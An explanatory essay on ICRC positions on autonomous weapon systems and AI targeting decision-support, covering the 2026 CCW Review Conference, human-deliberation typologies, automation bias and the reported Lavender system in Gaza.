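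The ICRC also appeals to precedent. States have banned weapons that general IHL would not have prohibited in every case, and have often protected people more strictly than objects. Many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC thinks such bans work best when adopted before armies field the weapon, as happened with blinding lasers in 1995.

That opportunity may be closing. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no AWS other than mines in use against people. By November 2026, activists were saying that in a few conflict zones armed forces had deployed drones able to strike targets independently, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

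The ban can also look too narrow. An AWS that sinks a warship may kill hundreds of sailors, although nobody chose that ship or deliberated about its crew. The ICRC says its ethical concerns extend to any AWS that endangers people and are most acute when people are the direct target. Yet its proposals would allow attacks on warships, because a warship's legal status is stable. The ban's boundary is therefore easier to defend legally than ethically.

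### The working paper of August 2026

In March 2024 the ICRC said that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty did not list it as a requirement. By mid-2026 the expert group had a draft text that did list it. The draft also prohibited the use of AWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and it called for testing in realistic conditions.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this text a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. However, the draft did not ban targeting people, and the group had removed an earlier clause that restricted AWS to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed restoring that clause and adding a ban on weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", language that closely follows the treaty banning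 anti-personnel mines.

The working paper gives two reasons for the ban that were outside the scope of the ICRC's 2025 paper. The first is that police and other security forces might start using weapons built for war. Human rights law allows these forces to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a standard that an AWS probably could not meet. The second is that the weapons might spread to armed groups, criminals and terrorists. Both risks arise once the weapons exist, so a commander's lawful use of them would not remove either one.

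### The Review Conference of November 2026

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly urged states to open negotiations on a binding treaty and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", as *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* recounts. When they renewed the appeal in August 2026, states had not begun negotiating. They now described the CCW's Review Conference in November as the clearest path for states to decide to negotiate.

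The expert group's previous mandate gave it the modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). In another United Nations transcript, its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

Support for going further was broad. On 22 October, 50 states, including Brazil, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. Halfway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, put the number of states backing a binding treaty at 98. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

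The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. According to ABC News, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States.

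*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he was not a neutral observer. He reports that at about two in the morning the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer a commitment that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The ICRC had recommended that structure of prohibitions and restrictions since 2021.

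The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because states are now supposed to work out an instrument, not just its elements. It still falls well short of the 2023 appeal, since states have neither concluded a treaty nor agreed to negotiate one, and have left open whether the instrument will be binding. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog and not an official position, urged states on 3 December to return to a specific ban on AWS that target people.

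## When people approve targets that software recommends

The binding rules the ICRC seeks would cover only weapons that strike without human intervention. Yet armed forces also use AI to suggest targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (Global Issues, November 2026), a UN News report on a Security Council debate, described AI as "already assisting in targeting". A person who approves such suggestions can trust the software too much, just as someone supervising an autonomous weapon can.

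### What decision-support software does

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) describes AI-DSS as systems that draw on data such as satellite images, social media posts and mobile phone signals to give decision makers analyses, recommendations and predictions.

Suppose an army is looking for rocket launchers. One program scans drone video and marks vehicles of the right shape. Another compares their positions with past launch sites and with phones that have been nearby. The software then ranks the vehicles, and an analyst sees a map with labels and scores. The analyst passes a target to a commander, who orders a strike, and a pilot carries it out.

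A sensor reading triggers an AWS, whereas the output of an AI-DSS goes to a person, who must act on it before anything happens. An AI-DSS need not be connected to a weapon. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a June 2019 position paper that it later updated, the ICRC considers an AI system to be an AWS if it directly initiates an attack instead of giving people "advice".

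The ICRC notes that the same target recognition software could control a weapon or advise a person. When it advises a person, the only difference is what that person does between the recommendation and the strike.

### Four ways of deciding on a target

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four types of deliberation, building on a classification by the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and others.

| Type | What the weapon system does | What the user does | How the 2020 report classifies it |
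|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies force to the target the user has picked | Deliberates about the target before every use of force | Remote-controlled weapon |
| 2 | Provides a list of targets | Chooses which ones to attack | Remote-controlled, if the user deliberates adequately |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves the attack | Remote-controlled, if the user deliberates adequately |
| 4 | Selects a target and applies force | Can veto or cancel the attack | AWS |

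The condition attached to types 2 and 3 is important because a user might merely rubber-stamp the machine's calculation. Boulanin and colleagues warn that these systems could then in effect be AWS "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". A person would still press the button, but without making a judgement about the target.

Choosing from a list does not necessarily give an operator much more control than approving a single target. The operator can pick the three highest-scoring names out of ten without checking whether any of the ten is a lawful target.

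The warning is about weapon systems, but the same reasoning applies when the software runs in an office and a separate aircraft drops the bomb, because it still matters whether anyone judged the target.

How long adequate deliberation takes depends on the target, so no single figure would make sense, and Boulanin and colleagues do not give one. An officer may need only seconds to confirm that a tank in an empty desert is a tank, but much longer to check a claim that a man belongs to an armed group because of whom he telephones. Boulanin and colleagues do say that users' awareness depends partly on whether they can see the target and its surroundings, for example on video, or only an abstract marker on a screen. A user who sees only a label and a score has little to check the label against, and may miss details that video could show, such as children beside a vehicle.

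### The same signature, different results

In a hypothetical case, software recommends 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong. Reviewers approve all 90 correct recommendations and catch some of the errors, so the number of wrong targets they approve depends on the quality of their review.

| Invented figures | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 3 |
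| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 7 |
| Total targets approved | 92 | 97 |

In both cases a person approved every target, and the overall approval rates are similar. A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, since reviewers should accept most recommendations from good software. To tell the two situations apart, an army would have to know how many errors its reviewers catch. It could find out in exercises by adding known errors to the recommendations.

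The number of recommendations also affects how many wrong targets a reviewer approves. A reviewer with eight hours to check 100 targets has nearly five minutes for each. With 1,000 targets, the time falls to 29 seconds. Suppose the software's error rate has meanwhile halved, so that 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, but the hurried reviewer still catches three errors in ten. The reviewer then approves 35 wrong targets, compared with two under careful review of the original 100. The army might accept the faster pace because it also finds many more genuine targets.

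### How the ICRC's explanation developed

In its 2019 paper, the ICRC described decision support as perhaps the broadest use of AI in war, covering detention and military strategy as well as targeting. It accepted that analysing more information faster could lead to better decisions, but warned that relying too heavily on the software's analyses could lead to worse ones, especially if users could not understand how the software reached its results.

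Machine learning software can make mistakes that a person never would. The ICRC cites an experiment in which researchers made an image classifier label a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. A human reviewer is valuable because people and machines tend to fail in different ways, but that benefit is lost if the reviewer accepts the software's label without checking the image.

On speed, the ICRC mainly proposed that armed forces may need to design and use these systems to inform decisions at "human speed". It said human control and judgement are essential but not sufficient, for much the same reasons it gives about people who supervise weapons. It also asked for predictable, explainable software and rigorous testing in realistic conditions.

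The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of IHL and human rights, then consulted experts at workshops in November 2022. The ICRC's resulting report, *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*, appeared in March 2024. It records the consultation but does not state the ICRC's official position. The ICRC later cited it for the point that automation bias is particularly strong under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

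Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl opened a series on the ICRC's blog with *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, which warns that human judgement could erode. Zhou is a legal adviser at the ICRC and Greipl is a researcher at the Geneva Academy, so the post combines the views of a staff member and a guest.

The April 2025 submission gives a fuller official account of how over-reliance can arise. The ICRC points to several difficulties that, together with automation bias, make it harder for users to scrutinise a recommendation:

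- Speed: armed forces adopt AI-DSS partly to plan and decide faster than the enemy, which raises the risk of miscalculation and escalation.
- Opacity: with machine learning, the user may be unable to find out why the software produced a particular output.
- Poor data: reliable data are scarce in war. Enemies change their behaviour and try to deceive the software, so a model trained before a conflict may soon be out of date.
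- Linked systems: when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process.

Linked systems are a concern because their errors can accumulate. In an example that again uses invented figures, one program identifies a vehicle, another links it to an armed group, and a third estimates how many civilians are nearby. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only about 86% of cases, so roughly one recommendation in seven contains at least one error. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a later program may expose an earlier mistake, or may build on it and make it look better supported.

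Poor data can also mislead a reviewer who at first had good reason to trust the software. If a system is accurate in its first month and the enemy then changes tactics, its accuracy may fall before the reviewer's confidence does.

The ICRC says that, in practice, a person may attack solely on the basis of the software's output and become a "human rubber stamp". It says the person must assess whether the attack is lawful using all the information reasonably available, of which the output of the AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is only one part. It also says states should legally review AI systems that affect how their forces use weapons, and that models may need to be re-evaluated or retrained when conditions change. Its submission included new recommendations on AI-DSS. An ICRC representative told The National (2025) that the top priority was to keep human control and judgement within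 these systems.

The ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, put more emphasis on volume when she addressed the Security Council in September 2025. In the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, she said that the speed and scale of AI decision-support systems, made worse by automation bias, might lead to "simple rubber-stamping". The ICRC also lists over-reliance among the main risks in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, where it says it talks to technology companies about designing systems that support compliance with international humanitarian law.

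The experimental evidence applies better here than to supervising a missile battery, because the West Point cadets, like people approving recommended targets, had to decide whether to accept a machine's advice. Explanations of the software's output may help less than the ICRC hopes, since most of the reviewed experiments that provided them still found automation bias.

### Lavender in Gaza

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a University of Southern Denmark review of developments up to September 2024, describes armed forces using AI in many of the steps that lead to the use of force. One of the most disputed examples is Lavender, a system used by the Israeli military in Gaza.

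In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, but reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

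The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders cannot easily check either account. The officers were anonymous, and the military had an interest in defending its conduct. The accounts also partly concern different things. The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they said happened in practice, so the army could have had a strict rule even if some checks took only 20 seconds.

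In both accounts, people approved the targets, so the ICRC would not classify Lavender as an AWS. If the officers were right, however, the approvals were a clear case of the rubber-stamping that Boulanin and colleagues had warned about four years earlier. One officer could go through a list of 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, compared with more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each.

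### Whether such tools can protect civilians

The ICRC does not ask armed forces to give up AI decision support systems. Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the result as one source of information when they judge proportionality. The ICRC says AI could also help gather public information about where civilians are in a city, and help choose a weapon and method of attack that would harm fewer of them. It suggests building tools specifically for protection, such as software that tracks civilian movements or recognises the emblems that mark hospitals.

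Such tools could correct human errors. A tired analyst may miss a red cross on a roof that software would detect. But people may still trust the tools too much, so a protective tool is safer when it can only add reasons to stop an attack, and when commanders do not treat the lack of a warning as permission to proceed.

Supporters go further and argue that AI will make war less harmful to civilians overall. Droege answered in her 2025 speech that promoters had once presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. In today's most technologically advanced conflicts, the ICRC has seen "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians.

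This history is a good reason to distrust promises, but it does not show that AI caused the devastation. The choice of weapons, the rules for approving strikes and the decision to fight in cities may matter more. To isolate the effect of an AI-DSS, researchers would need to compare similar attacks planned with and without it, but armed forces rarely release the records this requires.

The argument about tempo is stronger because it applies even if the software is accurate. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, two ICRC staff members, made it in an October 2023 post on the organisation's blog. The post is not an official ICRC position. They wrote that armed forces sometimes slow down deliberately to reduce civilian casualties, a practice known as "tactical patience". Waiting gives them time to see who enters a building or whether a family lives there. Software that speeds up every decision may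 remove that time.

Speed could also help analysts check targets more carefully. If an AI-DSS saves an analyst an hour of searching through video, the analyst can spend that hour on checks. Whether civilians benefit then depends on how commanders use the time. If they use it to attack more targets, each target may get less scrutiny than before.

### A gap between two sets of rules

The ICRC has sought binding rules on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) since 2021, but its October 2025 legal paper on AWS does not cover AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS). This exclusion creates an incentive to keep a person in the process just for appearance. If a treaty banned AWS that target people, an army could add an approval button to such a weapon and argue that the ban no longer applied, even if the operator approved every target within seconds.

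The ICRC's texts only partly answer this question. According to the ICRC in 2025, a person who relies solely on an AI decision-support system has failed to assess whether the attack is lawful. Such an attack could violate existing law, whatever the category of weapon, notably the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. But a court or military investigator would have to establish the violation for a particular attack, and the violation would not make the system an autonomous weapon system or bring it under the new restrictions.

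Boulanin and colleagues would treat a weapon as an AWS in effect if human approval of its targets were only nominal, but the ICRC has not clearly adopted that test. Its FAQ defines AWS as systems that can select and engage targets "without further human intervention", but does not specify whether a perfunctory approval counts as intervention.

The ICRC does not ask for binding rules on AI-DSS in the FAQ either. But in its 2025 submission, it said that states could reinforce existing law "where necessary" with new legal instruments, operational guidance or policy measures, depending on the use. A few months later, Droege asked for a binding treaty on AWS, but only for "structured discussions" on military AI more broadly.

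ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the Security Council on 24 November 2026, three days after the CCW conference ended. The full title of her statement, the ICRC's *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), states that none of these should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control. That principle is broad enough to cover AI decision-support systems, but it does not by itself settle whether they need a treaty.

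A group of legal scholars called for urgent regulation of AI decision-support systems, which they said had received far less scrutiny than autonomous weapon systems, according to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025).

The ICRC has reason to be cautious. AI decision support systems range from software that maps hospitals to software that ranks people for attack, so one set of rules for all of them would be hard to write. A ban modelled on the one for autonomous weapon systems could also take away tools that protect civilians. A narrower rule would count an approval as human intervention only if the approver had the time, information and authority to judge the specific target. States would then need more than a signature to verify that these conditions were met.
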